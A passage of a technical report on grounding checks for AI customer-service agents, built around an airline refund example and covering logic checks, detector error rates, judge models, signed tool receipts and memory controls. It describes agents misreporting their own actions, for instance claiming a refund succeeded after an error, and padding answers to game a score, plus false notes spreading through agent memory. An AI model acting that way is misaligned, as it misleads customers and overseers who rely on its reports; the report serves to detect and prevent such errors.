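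| Impossible | The customer claims to have booked both 3 hours ago and last month. | Look for a contradiction in the input, then in the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The customer flies "next Friday", and the translating models disagree about the date. | Define the variables more clearly or ask the customer |

The other two results mean that the input was too complex or that some of it had no translation.

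"Satisfiable" is the most useful result for detecting omissions. It means the solver found one situation in which the answer is true and another in which it is false. For example, if the customer hasn't given a departure date, the answer "refundable" is true 20 days before departure but may be false 3 days before. Comparing the two situations identifies the missing condition. The other procedures can miss an omission because most of the answer's words still match the source.

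The rule has to be complete. As written above, it guarantees a free refund when all three conditions hold but doesn't cover other cases. If a customer flies in 3 days and the agent promises a free refund, the result is only "satisfiable", because no rule forbids that refund. To get "invalid", the airline has to add the reverse rule that a basic fare is refundable without a fee only if all three conditions hold. The variable "days to departure" also needs a definition, so the policy's owner first has to settle the ambiguity in version 7.

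The guarantee covers only the solver's step. Language models do the translation, and AWS acknowledges that it may contain errors. The service measures confidence by the share of translating models that agree, but several models can make the same mistake. Errors can also occur when rules are extracted from the policy, and AWS provides a report that links each rule to its source text so that someone who knows the policy can review it.

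A valid result also covers only what the variables describe. In an example from AWS, the check may accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is genuine. In the airline's draft, "the money will arrive in 5 days" couldn't be translated unless the policy had a variable for payment times. AWS reports such gaps separately, but its ranking of results from worst to best doesn't include them. The airline's software should therefore check for them as well as the overall result.

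Formal logic suits eligibility rules with clear conditions, but not free text. AWS recommends ordinary code for checks on individual characters. AWS also advises against making the translation step calculate values, so the airline's software should work out the hours since booking from the database and supply the number.

### Combining the verdicts

With a verdict on each claim, the simplest summary is the share that the source supports. Min and colleagues define the score of an answer y as

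f(y) = (1 / |A|) · Σ 1[a is supported by C]

where A is the list of claims in the answer, |A| is their number, C is the source, and 1[…] equals 1 for each supported claim a and 0 for any other. They then average this score over all the answers a model gives.

The formula was meant for comparing models. It assumes that nobody disputes whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates all three assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting them, but replies about refunds don't, because a wrong fee matters more than a wrong menu name.

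Suppose a reply contains 20 claims, of which 19 are correct directions around the website and one is a false refund deadline. It scores 95%. An answer with n claims and one error scores 1 − 1/n, so it passes a threshold t once n is at least 1/(1 − t). At a threshold of 90%, ten claims are enough. An agent can therefore raise its score by adding harmless, correct claims without removing the false deadline.

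Google Cloud's overall support score is loosely such an average. In one of its examples, the answer names the right director for *Titanic* but wrongly puts Brad Pitt in the cast. The score is 0.54, close to the 0.5 that one supported claim out of two would give. The service can also return a score for each claim, and the airline should use those.

A check can instead take the best or the worst result. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a relevance test that counts a whole response as relevant if any part of it is. That rule would be dangerous for factual support. AWS's logic-based check uses the worst finding, which is the right rule for high-impact claims because the message fails if any one of them fails.

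The worst-result rule is more likely to stop a long message by mistake. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its errors are independent, the rule will stop about a third of 20-claim messages in which every claim is supported. The airline reduces these mistakes by blocking messages only over high-impact claims and just recording the check's results for the rest.

A single pass-or-fail result also discards information. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (Al Mouatamid, Bonnin and Zahir, 2026) describes a system that answers yes-or-no questions about French marine environmental law. It outputs 1 for a complete and wholly affirmative answer and 0 for anything else, so a 0 can mean either that the law contains no such rule or that the answer was incomplete. The airline should keep the verdict on each claim along with the overall result, because the refunds desk needs to know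 why a message failed.

### Acting on the result

Some services act on the result and others only report it. AWS's *Contextual Grounding* describes a filter that blocks any response scoring below a set threshold. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the logic-based check returns findings without blocking anything. The customer's own software has to act on them, so an airline that switched on the check without writing that software would log errors but not stop them. The check also works only on complete responses, so the gateway has to hold the reply until the check finishes instead of displaying it word by word.

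Microsoft's service can rewrite unsupported text. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the draft answer is 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The number now matches the source, but the corrected answer omits the date, which the customer needs to judge whether the rate is still current.

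When a check fails, Gloo recommends a more cautious sequence in which the agent searches more widely, tries once more, and declines to answer if that also fails. The wider search helps if the first one missed the right passage, but it only delays the hand-over if no approved source covers the question.

### The airline's draft

The check reaches the following verdicts on the reply about the refund.

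| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fares can be refunded within 24 hours of booking. | Refund policy, version 7 | Contradicted, because the seven-day condition is missing |
| The airline deducts a $25 fee from the refund. | Refund policy, version 7 | Contradicted: there is no fee |
| The airline has refunded this customer's basic fare. | Payment system | Supported only if the system's record shows the payment |
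| The money will arrive in 5 days. | No approved source | Not found |

The fee is the easiest error to detect. An exact-match search shows that "$25" doesn't appear in the policy, and a classifier or judge can detect that "without a fee" contradicts a $25 fee.

The missing condition is harder to catch. Matching finds "24 hours" in the policy, and the embeddings of the two sentences are very close. The reply's sentence is true of some basic fares, so a classifier may accept it, even though the airline's rule treats a missing condition as a contradiction. A judge can apply that rule if the prompt contains it. The logic-based check should return "satisfiable", because the answer depends on a departure date that isn't in the reply.

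None of the five procedures can confirm the refund from the policy, because the policy doesn't record what the agent did. The 5-day figure may well be accurate, since the model's training data probably included similar times from many companies, but the check has nothing to compare the figure with.

The airline's rule sends a draft back to the agent for one rewrite if a claim is contradicted, and sends the case to the refunds desk if a claim isn't found. This draft has both faults, and the rule doesn't specify which response comes first. Escalating is the cautious choice, but a person would then have to handle every draft with an invented delivery time. The airline could allow one rewrite first, provided that the agent deletes unsupported claims instead of rewording them and escalates if the customer had asked about the missing information.

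The rewrite has to start from the policy. If software only deleted "minus a $25 fee" and the 5 days, the reply would read, "Basic fares can be refunded within 24 hours of booking. I have refunded yours." The reply would still omit the seven-day condition, and the airline would still need to look up the payment.

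## How often do grounding checks get it wrong?

A grounding check can accept an unsupported claim (a *false pass*), such as a refund promise without its seven-day condition, or reject a supported one (a *false alarm*). False passes reach the customer, while false alarms delay correct answers and add to the refunds desk's queue.

Four counts are enough to measure both kinds of error. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) trained a language model to detect hallucinations and ran it on 2,700 answers that people had labelled. A hallucination here is anything in an answer that the supplied source doesn't support, even if it is true.

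| | Detector flagged the answer | Detector passed the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a hallucination | 740 | 203 (false passes) | 943 |
| People found none | 176 (false alarms) | 1,581 | 1,757 |
| Total | 916 | 1,784 | 2,700 |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

- *Recall* is the share of hallucinated answers that the check catches: 740 / 943, or 78.5%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really contain a hallucination: 740 / 916, or 80.8%.
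- The *false alarm rate* is the share of clean answers that the check flags: 176 / 1,757, or 10.0%.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of clean answers that the check passes: (78.5% + 90.0%) / 2, or 84.2%.

Some studies report only F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either is low.

Balanced accuracy is useful because a check that does nothing can score well on ordinary accuracy. If 2% of answers contain a hallucination, a check that passes every answer is 98% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are. In this test, 35% of the answers contained a hallucination, and the detector's precision was 81%. If only 3% did and the detector kept the same recall and false alarm rate, it would catch about 24 of the 30 bad answers in every thousand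 but also flag 97 good ones, so its precision would fall to about 20%.

Mulakkayala and colleagues then used software to repair the flagged answers. The 203 false passes, 11% of the answers that the detector passed, were not flagged, so a user would have received them unchanged. The counts also slightly overstate the detector's accuracy, because they come from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable output.

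### The shared test sets

The 2,700 test answers come from RAGTruth, a public dataset. According to *LUMINA* (2025), it has another 15,090 answers for training detectors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 wrote the answers. *LettuceDetect* (2025) reports that the models answered questions from web passages, summarised news articles and wrote reviews of businesses from structured data.

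In *RAGTruth* (2024), two people independently labelled each answer. They marked the exact words that the source didn't support and classified them as a conflict or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. They agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and on 78.8% of the marked passages. In one example, the source reads "lowest 75% or highest 25%" and the answer reads "highest 75%". The labeller called this an evident conflict, but a check that only looks for the number in the source would pass it.

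*CORTEX* (2026) calls RAGTruth the only public test set of its kind with human labels fine enough to score a detector on individual tokens, the word fragments that models process. But the answers in RAGTruth came from old models, and the weak ones made most of the errors. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the share of question-answering responses with a hallucination ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama. A detector trained on RAGTruth therefore learns mainly from mistakes that a current model may no longer make.

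LLM-AggreFact is the collection of ten datasets on which the small checker from *MiniCheck* matched GPT-4. Different research groups made the datasets, so no single figure for annotator agreement covers all the labels. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck once topped the ranking, so a large general model had no clear advantage over a small specialised one.

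*FaithBench* (2024) reports that detectors were only around 50% accurate on summaries that ten models wrote and people checked for errors. The benchmark contains only hard cases, from articles whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about, so that figure doesn't apply to ordinary summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported that OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench and GPT-4o reached 79.5%. Newer models have since replaced both, so a current judge model may well do better.

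FaithBench also has a label, "benign", for information that is missing from the article but supported by general knowledge. Such additions fail a strict grounding requirement, so an organisation that uses the test set has to decide which labels count as failures.

Errors in human labels limit how much any of these scores can mean. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a new test set whose labellers went through two rounds of training. Afterwards, individual labellers were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If one label in ten is wrong, even a perfect check will score only about 90%.

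### Planted errors and plausible ones

Researchers often create the errors they use to test grounding checks, by swapping answers between questions or inserting a contradiction, so that they know exactly which answers are wrong. Real errors tend to be harder to spot because an agent adds a small detail or leaves out a condition, and everything else in the answer matches the source.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested embedding-based checks for hallucinations. The main check gave equal weight to embedding similarity, an entailment classifier and a word-by-word similarity score. For each test set, Sinha scored a group of hallucinated answers, set the threshold to catch 95% of them, and then measured how many correct answers the check flagged at that threshold.

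| Source of the hallucinated answers | Caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped between questions (Natural Questions) | 95.8% | 0% |
| Biographies by GPT-3 (WikiBio) | 96.5% | 50% |
| Answers by six models (RAGTruth) | 94.5% | 88% |
| False answers by ChatGPT (HaluEval) | 94.5% | 100% |

The check perfectly separated swapped answers, which scored 0.49 on average, from correct ones, which averaged 0.11. On HaluEval it flagged every correct answer, because incorrect answers scored only slightly higher on average (0.33) than correct ones (0.30). With the target lowered to 80%, it still flagged 90% of correct answers.

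Two of the rates rest on little data, because the test included only 65 correct answers from RAGTruth, and 92% of the WikiBio texts contained hallucinations, which left few correct ones. The evidence against embedding similarity is still strong, since a much larger commercial embedding model also flagged every correct HaluEval answer. The evidence against entailment classifiers is weaker. One older classifier did just as badly, but a combination of two caught 93% of the hallucinations with a false alarm rate of 57%, and Sinha didn't test MiniCheck.

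A judge model did much better. Sinha's abstract calls the model GPT-4, but the experiment used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The judge flagged only 7% of correct HaluEval answers, whereas the embedding check would have flagged about 78% if set to catch the same share of hallucinations. But the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, so Sinha's conclusion that reasoning solves the task is too generous.

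Sinha also expects embedding checks to get worse as models improve, because better models' errors read more like correct answers. The results only partly support this. GPT-3's cruder errors were easier to detect than ChatGPT's, but on RAGTruth the false alarm rate was almost the same for OpenAI's models (89%), Mistral (88%) and Llama 2 (86%).

The check by Yu and colleagues, which uses the answering model's internal activations, also detects planted contradictions better than partly supported answers. They report AUROC, the chance that a check ranks a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For Llama 3's answers to questions that require several facts, the check scored 0.99 on contradictions and 0.86 on answers that the source only partly supported. On medical questions, the two scores were much closer, at 0.998 and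 0.976.

### Easy and subtle errors in numbers

How easy a number is to check depends on how the text presents it. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) had versions of a small Mistral model summarise 240 financial texts, 80 of them excerpts from real annual reports. Extra training on financial writing made the model invent figures. Li and Liu's software found an invented sum of money in 82.5% of summaries after one kind of training and in 90.8% after a second kind that added arithmetic. The abstract gives 98% for the second kind, but the tables don't support that figure. One version wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, whatever the source contained.

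The software that looked for these errors used pattern matching and simple comparisons with the source, not a judge model. Two people independently labelled a sample of its results. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Type of error | Example | Missed by the software | False alarm rate | Agreement between people |
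|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: a sum with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 13.0% | 0.88 |
| Covert-explicit: a quantity without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 3.8% | 0.66 |
| Covert-implicit: a trend without a number | "revenue increased" | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 12.0% | 0.45 |

The software caught nearly all the overt errors and little more than half of the others. People also agreed less about the subtle errors. Li and Liu left out the cases on which the two people disagreed, 40 of them in the last row, so the true miss rates may be higher. (With those cases included, each row's counts add up to 150 summaries, although the paper describes a sample of 200.)

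The 46.6% figure probably exaggerates how hard a missing currency is to handle. Of the 34 misses, 32 came from source texts with no absolute figures, and the software never flagged a covert-explicit error for any such text, apparently because of a gap in its rules. The specially trained models also put an overt error in nearly every summary of those texts, so a gateway that withholds the whole message would usually have stopped these summaries anyway.

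### False alarms and their consequences

A grounding check can catch most unsupported claims and still raise many false alarms. In the second stage of their study, Mulakkayala and colleagues split the 916 flagged answers into claims and had a judge model, Qwen 2.5, compare each claim with its source. Among the 6,921 claims they could match to human labels, Qwen caught 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported ones (85.8% recall), but it also flagged 1,549 that people had not marked as unsupported. Its precision was 40.1%, so about three in five flags were false alarms.

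Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. At the strictest setting tested, recall rose to 91.0% and precision fell to 33.1%. At the most lenient, recall was 78.9% and precision was 46.4%.

The researchers compared deleting a flagged claim, replacing it with a sentence from the source, and rewriting it. In one example, the answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible 15-year term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the supported one. Replacement went wrong for a restaurant review, where a sentence about the menu replaced a claim about the atmosphere.

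Across all 916 answers, deletion kept 64.3% of the text and rewriting kept 80.1%. Each method changed 83.5% of the 176 answers in which human labellers found nothing wrong. Some of those changes may have removed errors that the labellers missed, but the study can't show how many.

Three judge models then rated the answers before and after repair. All three found fewer hallucinations after repair and rated deletion as the most effective method, but their ratings of how much it helped varied widely. Before repair, they accepted only 25.6%, 21.6% and 2.3% of the 176 clean answers. These answers were probably harder than average, because the detector had already wrongly flagged them. Even so, a gateway that relied on one of these judges would send most such answers to a person unnecessarily.

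### When a judge catches almost nothing

GPT judges did far worse in a study of mental-health chatbots, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 4,418 responses, of which 87 contained a hallucination. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and carers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disputes. The researchers also used a public set of 994 responses.

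GPT-4o-mini caught 9.3% of the hallucinations in the first set and 1.6% in the second. Among newer models tested on the first set, GPT-5 caught 15.4% and the reasoning model o3 caught 7.6%. GPT-5 was still 93.6% accurate because most responses contained no hallucination, so accuracy alone would mislead a buyer about how many hallucinations it misses.

These results don't measure a grounding check, because the judge received the user's message and the chatbot's response but no source document, and had to rely on its own knowledge. Some of the hallucinations were also unusual. For example, a chatbot introduced itself "as a licensed mental health professional", and the judge considered the response mostly accurate. A grounding check would have an approved source to consult, and the airline could list statements about the agent's identity as claims that need support.

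The labels are also questionable. Hussain and colleagues asked 233 people to find the errors and kept only the 55 who scored above a minimum. Those 55 had an average F1 of 0.54, and licensed mental-health providers did worse than members of the public. A simple classifier that used only features such as length, punctuation and hedging words reached 0.66. It had no information about mental health, so much of what it learned must have been about the style of the responses. The study is good evidence that a judge without a source can miss most errors in a specialised subject, but it doesn't measure how often a judge given the airline's refund policy would miss one.

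### Thresholds on new material

A score threshold that works on one kind of material may not work on another. To catch 95% of hallucinations, Sinha's check needed a threshold of 0.47 on swapped answers and 0.06 on HaluEval. In a study by Mulakkayala and colleagues that used a single threshold throughout, Qwen flagged 49.6% of claims in question answering and 34.3% in summarisation.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) reports the same problem in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The paper tests Jev on 44 sets covering ten kinds of failure, including hallucination sets drawn from RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact. Jev generally ranked bad items above good ones, with a median AUROC of 0.886, but its stated probabilities were off by a median of about 17 percentage points, compared with 7 expected from chance. The paper recommends refitting the threshold on ten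 labelled items. This helped where Jev had flagged too little, but slightly lowered F1 on the sets with the most reliable labels, so ten items may be too few.

Yu and colleagues set up their check on medical questions, applied it unchanged to general ones, and lost only 2–3 points of AUROC. This shows that the check can still tell better answers from worse ones on a new subject. But AUROC measures ranking and does not depend on the threshold, so the old threshold may not catch the same share of errors.

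The airline should therefore set its threshold using its own agent's drafts, labelled by people who know the refund policy. The sample should include drafts that leave out a condition, because planted contradictions represent these errors worst.

### Do the writer and the judge share mistakes?

A judge from the same model family as the agent may have learned the same errors from similar training data. If both have learned to expect airlines to charge for cancellations, the agent may invent a fee and the judge may fail to flag it. A direct test would have judges from several model families check answers from all of those families, then measure whether each judge misses more of its own family's errors than of the others'. None of the studies described here ran such a test, so the evidence is indirect.

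Some evidence supports the suspicion that models judge their own repairs too favorably. In the repair study, the same Qwen model chose which claims to repair and later served as one of the three judges. Deletion reduced the share of answers judged to contain a hallucination by 39 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 26 with Llama and only 4 with Gemma. A model that deletes the claims it classifies as unsupported is likely to find fewer hallucinations in what remains. But Gemma flagged nearly everything both before and after deletion, which left little room for improvement. Qwen also agreed with the human labels more than the other two did, so it may simply have been the better judge.

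The same study contains some evidence against favouritism. A smaller Qwen model wrote the rewritten claims, yet the Qwen judge put deletion 10.8 points ahead of rewriting, a wider gap than Llama's 5.2 or Gemma's 2.7.

Models from different families can share mistakes as well. On FaithBench, the Qwen, Llama and GPT-4o judges had balanced accuracies of 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 86% of the time, but the actual figure was 80.7%, only slightly better than GPT-4o alone. FaithBench's cases are unusually ambiguous, which may explain some of the overlap. Choosing a judge from another family is an easy precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the judges' errors will be independent.

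### What checks catch well, and what combining them adds

Checks are reliable for some kinds of error. Li and Liu's software caught 98.9% of invented sums of money. Yu and colleagues' GPT-4o judge detected planted contradictions with an AUROC of 0.94–0.95, whether Llama, Qwen or Mistral had written the answer. Qwen's recall of 85.8% on claims in the repair study is also useful if a false alarm only means checking a claim again.

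Adding more judges and taking a vote helps little. When FaithBench added o3-mini to the three other judges, the vote's balanced accuracy was 80.2%, below the 84.0% that o3-mini achieved alone, because the weaker judges could outvote it. In the mental-health study, a majority vote of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.37. Lowering the threshold for flagging a response raised the F1 to 0.56.

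A classifier trained to combine the three models' scores reached 0.73. Hussain and colleagues got the same result with a classifier trained on a single Llama model's probabilities and some basic text statistics, so the gain seems to come mainly from training on labelled examples rather than from using different models. Examples in the prompt can also help. On part of the public set, GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.23 with no examples to 0.52 with eight.

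Combining different kinds of check makes more sense, because each can cover a known weakness of another. The airline could use exact matching for amounts and booking references, fixed rules for refund conditions, and a judge for everything else. It could then reject a message when either of two checks flags it. If each check independently catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct messages, together they catch 96% of errors and wrongly flag 19% of correct messages. If both checks miss the same errors, the airline gets more false alarms without catching more errors.

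Running the checks one after another takes less computation, since the second examines only what the first has flagged. Sinha suggests putting a fast embedding filter in front of a slower judge. This reduces false alarms, but the second check can't catch errors that the first has missed. The 203 hallucinated answers in the repair study went undetected because the first check passed them, so the claim-by-claim check never ran on them.

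## How can an agent's statements about its own actions be checked?

Checking an agent's statement that "I have refunded your ticket" requires the records of the agent's tool call and of the payment system's response, since the refund policy can't confirm it. The customer would read the same statement if the agent had never called the refund tool, had entered the wrong booking number, or had received an error and reported success anyway.

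The evidence also has to support the specific claim. To say "I have requested your refund", an agent needs a record that the payment system accepted the request. To say "I have refunded your ticket", it needs a record that the payment was completed. The airline's systems can't confirm "The money is in your account", because that is a claim about the customer's bank.

Basu (2026) gives a similar example in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*: "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline." The sentence is true only if the agent called the email tool, the tool returned three emails from Alice, and those emails are about the deadline. Records can settle the first two conditions, but the third depends on what the emails mean.

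### Tool receipts

Basu proposes that software issue a signed receipt for every tool call. The zero-knowledge proofs in the title are a cryptographic way to prove that a particular model produced a particular output. They can take minutes per query, and a model that runs correctly but writes something false still passes. Receipts instead record what the tools returned. The method has six steps:

1. The model requests a tool call, such as a search for emails from Alice. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, carries it out.
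2. The runtime writes a receipt with a unique ID, the tool's name, the time, the duration, the number of results, and selected facts such as senders and subjects. It adds hashes of the input and the raw output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.
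4. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's ID, and writes its reply. It also lists its factual claims, with a type and a receipt ID for each.
5. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature, and applies the test for that type of claim.
6. The user sees the reply with trust labels, such as "Fully Verified" or "Partial".

The types come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies sources of knowledge.

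| Type of claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "Alice sent you 3 emails." | The receipt has the same count and sender |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline." | The receipt shows emails from Alice |
| Comparison | "Alice writes more often than Bob." | The comparison is valid; Basu gives no procedure |
| External source | "Rates will rise, according to Reuters." | A receipt shows that the agent fetched a Reuters page |
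| Absence | "No emails matched your search." | The receipt has a count of zero |
| Ungrounded | A claim with no tool evidence | None; the program flags it |

Some of these tests are weak. The inference test confirms only that the emails exist, so "Alice seems delighted about the deadline" would pass on the same evidence. The absence test confirms only that a search found nothing. If a customer has a booking but the airline's agent misspells their surname, the false statement "You have no booking with us" passes. To catch this error, the airline has to compare the search terms with the customer's details. The receipt contains only a hash of the terms, so the runtime has to store the terms themselves.

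Whether the emails are "about the deadline" is still a matter of interpretation, so a person or a judge model has to read them and decide. One email might have the subject "Deadline update", another might mention the deadline once in its last line, and a third might ask for "the slides by Friday". The agent can often avoid the problem by giving the three subject lines instead of describing the emails.

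Receipts can also show what a reply leaves out. Suppose the agent refunds a customer's outbound flight, cancels the return flight, and mentions only the refund. The checking program can then detect that no claim refers to the cancellation's receipt. Many unmentioned calls are harmless lookups, so the airline could require the agent to report only calls that change something.

The signature protects the record from the model but not from the airline, which holds the key, so an outside auditor of the airline would still want the payment system's own log. Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature as specified covers only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change 3 results to 5 without invalidating it. Signing every field would prevent this.

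### How well receipts work

Basu tested the method on 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 of each type.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a different sender | 89.1% |
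| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The paper's headline detection rate is 91%, but these six rates average 87%. The method wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. On the same scenarios, a trained classifier caught 68% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 10%, and a text-similarity check caught 52% with a false alarm rate of 18%.

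The check adds about 12 milliseconds and needs no extra call to a model. But for each tool, developers have to write code that picks out the facts to record, and the model has to list its claims. Claude models supplied the list about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The program treats a reply without a list as entirely ungrounded, so a correct reply can lose its trust label because of a formatting failure.

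The mechanism is more convincing than the percentages. The planted errors suit this method, since a lookup should catch a changed number or a nonexistent receipt ID. It is also unclear why the program missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, because Basu describes that test as deterministic. Basu acknowledges that a subtly misleading paraphrase could still get through.

Claims labelled "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned wrong data. An agent's claim that it made a payment would therefore pass verification if the system recorded the payment but the bank never sent it.

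Receipts aren't available when the airline delegates work to an agent whose tool calls the airline's software can't observe, such as another company's web-browsing agent. Basu's fallback is to fetch the cited pages again, rerun calculations and check that dates are consistent. These checks take 200–500 milliseconds and caught 78.4% of invented web addresses.

### How often do agents misstate what happened?

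The most useful figure would be how often an agent's reports about its own actions are false, but the available studies measure related errors instead.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what agents do after misreading a situation. They stopped agents at points where an error was likely, saved everything the agents had seen, and asked a range of models for the next action. In one case, an agent had to message Mark Johnson about his password, but the chat with Mike Chen was still open. The agent assumed it had switched chats and sent Mark's information to Mike. An agent with that false belief would presumably also report that it had messaged Mark.

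Models hallucinated in 26–44% of all the saved situations, and in 21–56% of those where an earlier action hadn't had its expected effect, as in the chat example. The researchers chose these situations because they were risky, so the rates don't apply to an agent's ordinary steps. The judge model agreed with human scores on only about 76% of a sample of 160. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

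*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more recent models could tell from a log what had happened. The models answered 529 questions about logs of an agent doing software tasks at a command line. Each log was tens of thousands of characters long. Fixed rules, rather than a judge model, scored the answers. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Type of question | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
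|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value in the log | 0.9 | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| Remembering earlier states | 2.8 | 10.2 | 34.3 |
| Cause and effect | 0.9 | 10.4 | 35.9 |
| Combining several parts of the log | 1.9 | 9.4 | 39.6 |
| Recognising that the log doesn't contain the answer | 23.1 | 39.4 | 47.1 |
| All questions | 5.9 | 15.7 | 38.4 |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread the log, but it gave a definite answer to nearly a quarter of the questions that couldn't be answered from the log. For the airline, such a question would arise if a payment request timed out. The correct report would be "I don't know whether the refund went through", and the likely error would be "I have refunded your ticket". More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 did worse on these questions at three of the four reasoning settings than with no reasoning.

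The results differed in a simple grid game with fires and floods, where GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.1% of questions about the limits of the evidence and 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, many of which required predicting what would happen next. A low error rate on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate on another.

In the command-line test, the models answered questions about another agent's log, so the rates don't measure how accurately they report their own work. The grid game provides some evidence on that: models that reason before answering often made fewer errors when they answered while moving through the game themselves than when they read a record of the same moves, though errors on memory and long tasks sometimes increased. Liu and colleagues also kept only difficult questions for the command-line test, so routine reports should be easier.

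Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, compared what an agent claimed with what its tools returned. They gave Kimi-k2.5, an open-weight model, almost 5,000 workplace tasks. In one, a human resources specialist asks the agent to find an employee, check her leave, create a test question, schedule an exam and supply the link. A judge model listed the claims in the agent's response that it could trace to tool outputs, then scored the response from 1 to 5.

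The agent's grounding score averaged 3.7, where 3 means that key claims are grounded but some notable ones are unsupported, and 4 means that most claims are traceable. The score can't be converted into a percentage of false claims. The agent averaged higher, at 4.08, for following the intended sequence of steps, although it executed only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. An agent can therefore complete a task in roughly the right order and still report details that its tools never returned.

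The agent completed more of the workflow when a simulated user supplied missing information and steered it, but its grounding got worse. Kimi-k2.5 also simulated the tools and the user, so errors may differ with real tools and customers.

Somerstep and colleagues divide poorly grounded responses into invented claims, misread tool outputs, and claims made without retrieving available evidence. Receipts can expose invented claims and some misread outputs. When the agent hasn't retrieved the evidence, it has to make the missing call. For example, if it drafts a reply telling a customer that a seat is free without checking, the airline should have it query the booking system before sending the reply, since deleting the sentence would leave the customer's question unanswered.

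### How a false statement spreads

Many agents save notes for later sessions or pass work to other agents. Suppose an airline's agent tries to refund a customer and the payment fails, but the agent saves "Refunded £60 on 3 May" to its memory. When the customer asks where the money is a week later, a second agent reads the note, replies that the airline has already paid, and refuses to issue a refund. It then saves a summary of the conversation, so memory contains two entries that appear to confirm each other.

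AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* warns that one false fact in memory becomes "ground truth for every agent that reads it next". In the grid game, even strong models sometimes treated a signpost as correct when it contradicted what they could observe, which supports the concern that models rely too readily on written notes.

A grounding check that accepts memory as a source won't stop the second agent, because the note supports the reply. The airline's rule avoids this by accepting only the payment system as evidence of a payment. The agent can use the note to learn that a refund was requested, but it has to look up the payment again before it reports one. This takes an extra tool call and removes the need to trust the first agent's report.

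Some memories, such as a customer's stated preference, can't be checked against another record, so an organisation also needs controls on memory itself. The first control is to check statements before saving them. AWS recommends comparing each output with its reference material and using a second model for high-stakes statements. In *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*, AWS adds that the checks must cover user inputs, tool outputs, messages between agents, and the automatic summaries that merge older memories. Otherwise, a false statement could enter memory through an unchecked summary.

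AWS also warns against relying on a model to report its own uncertainty, because the model may sound confident about something it invented. Basu's method has the same problem, since the model labels its own claims. If the model labels a guess as tool output, the guess may pass the inference test, though the program can still catch wrong counts and invented calls without the labels.

Recording where a saved statement came from makes it easier to question later. An online guide, *Memory security*, recommends recording each entry's source, owner, scope, reason for saving and expiry date, and blocking retrieval of any entry that lacks them. In the refund example, the source field would contain either the ID of a payment receipt or only "agent's reply, 3 May", and the second agent could treat the latter as an unconfirmed report. AWS also suggests signing sensitive memory entries. A signature reveals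 later tampering but doesn't show that the original entry was true.

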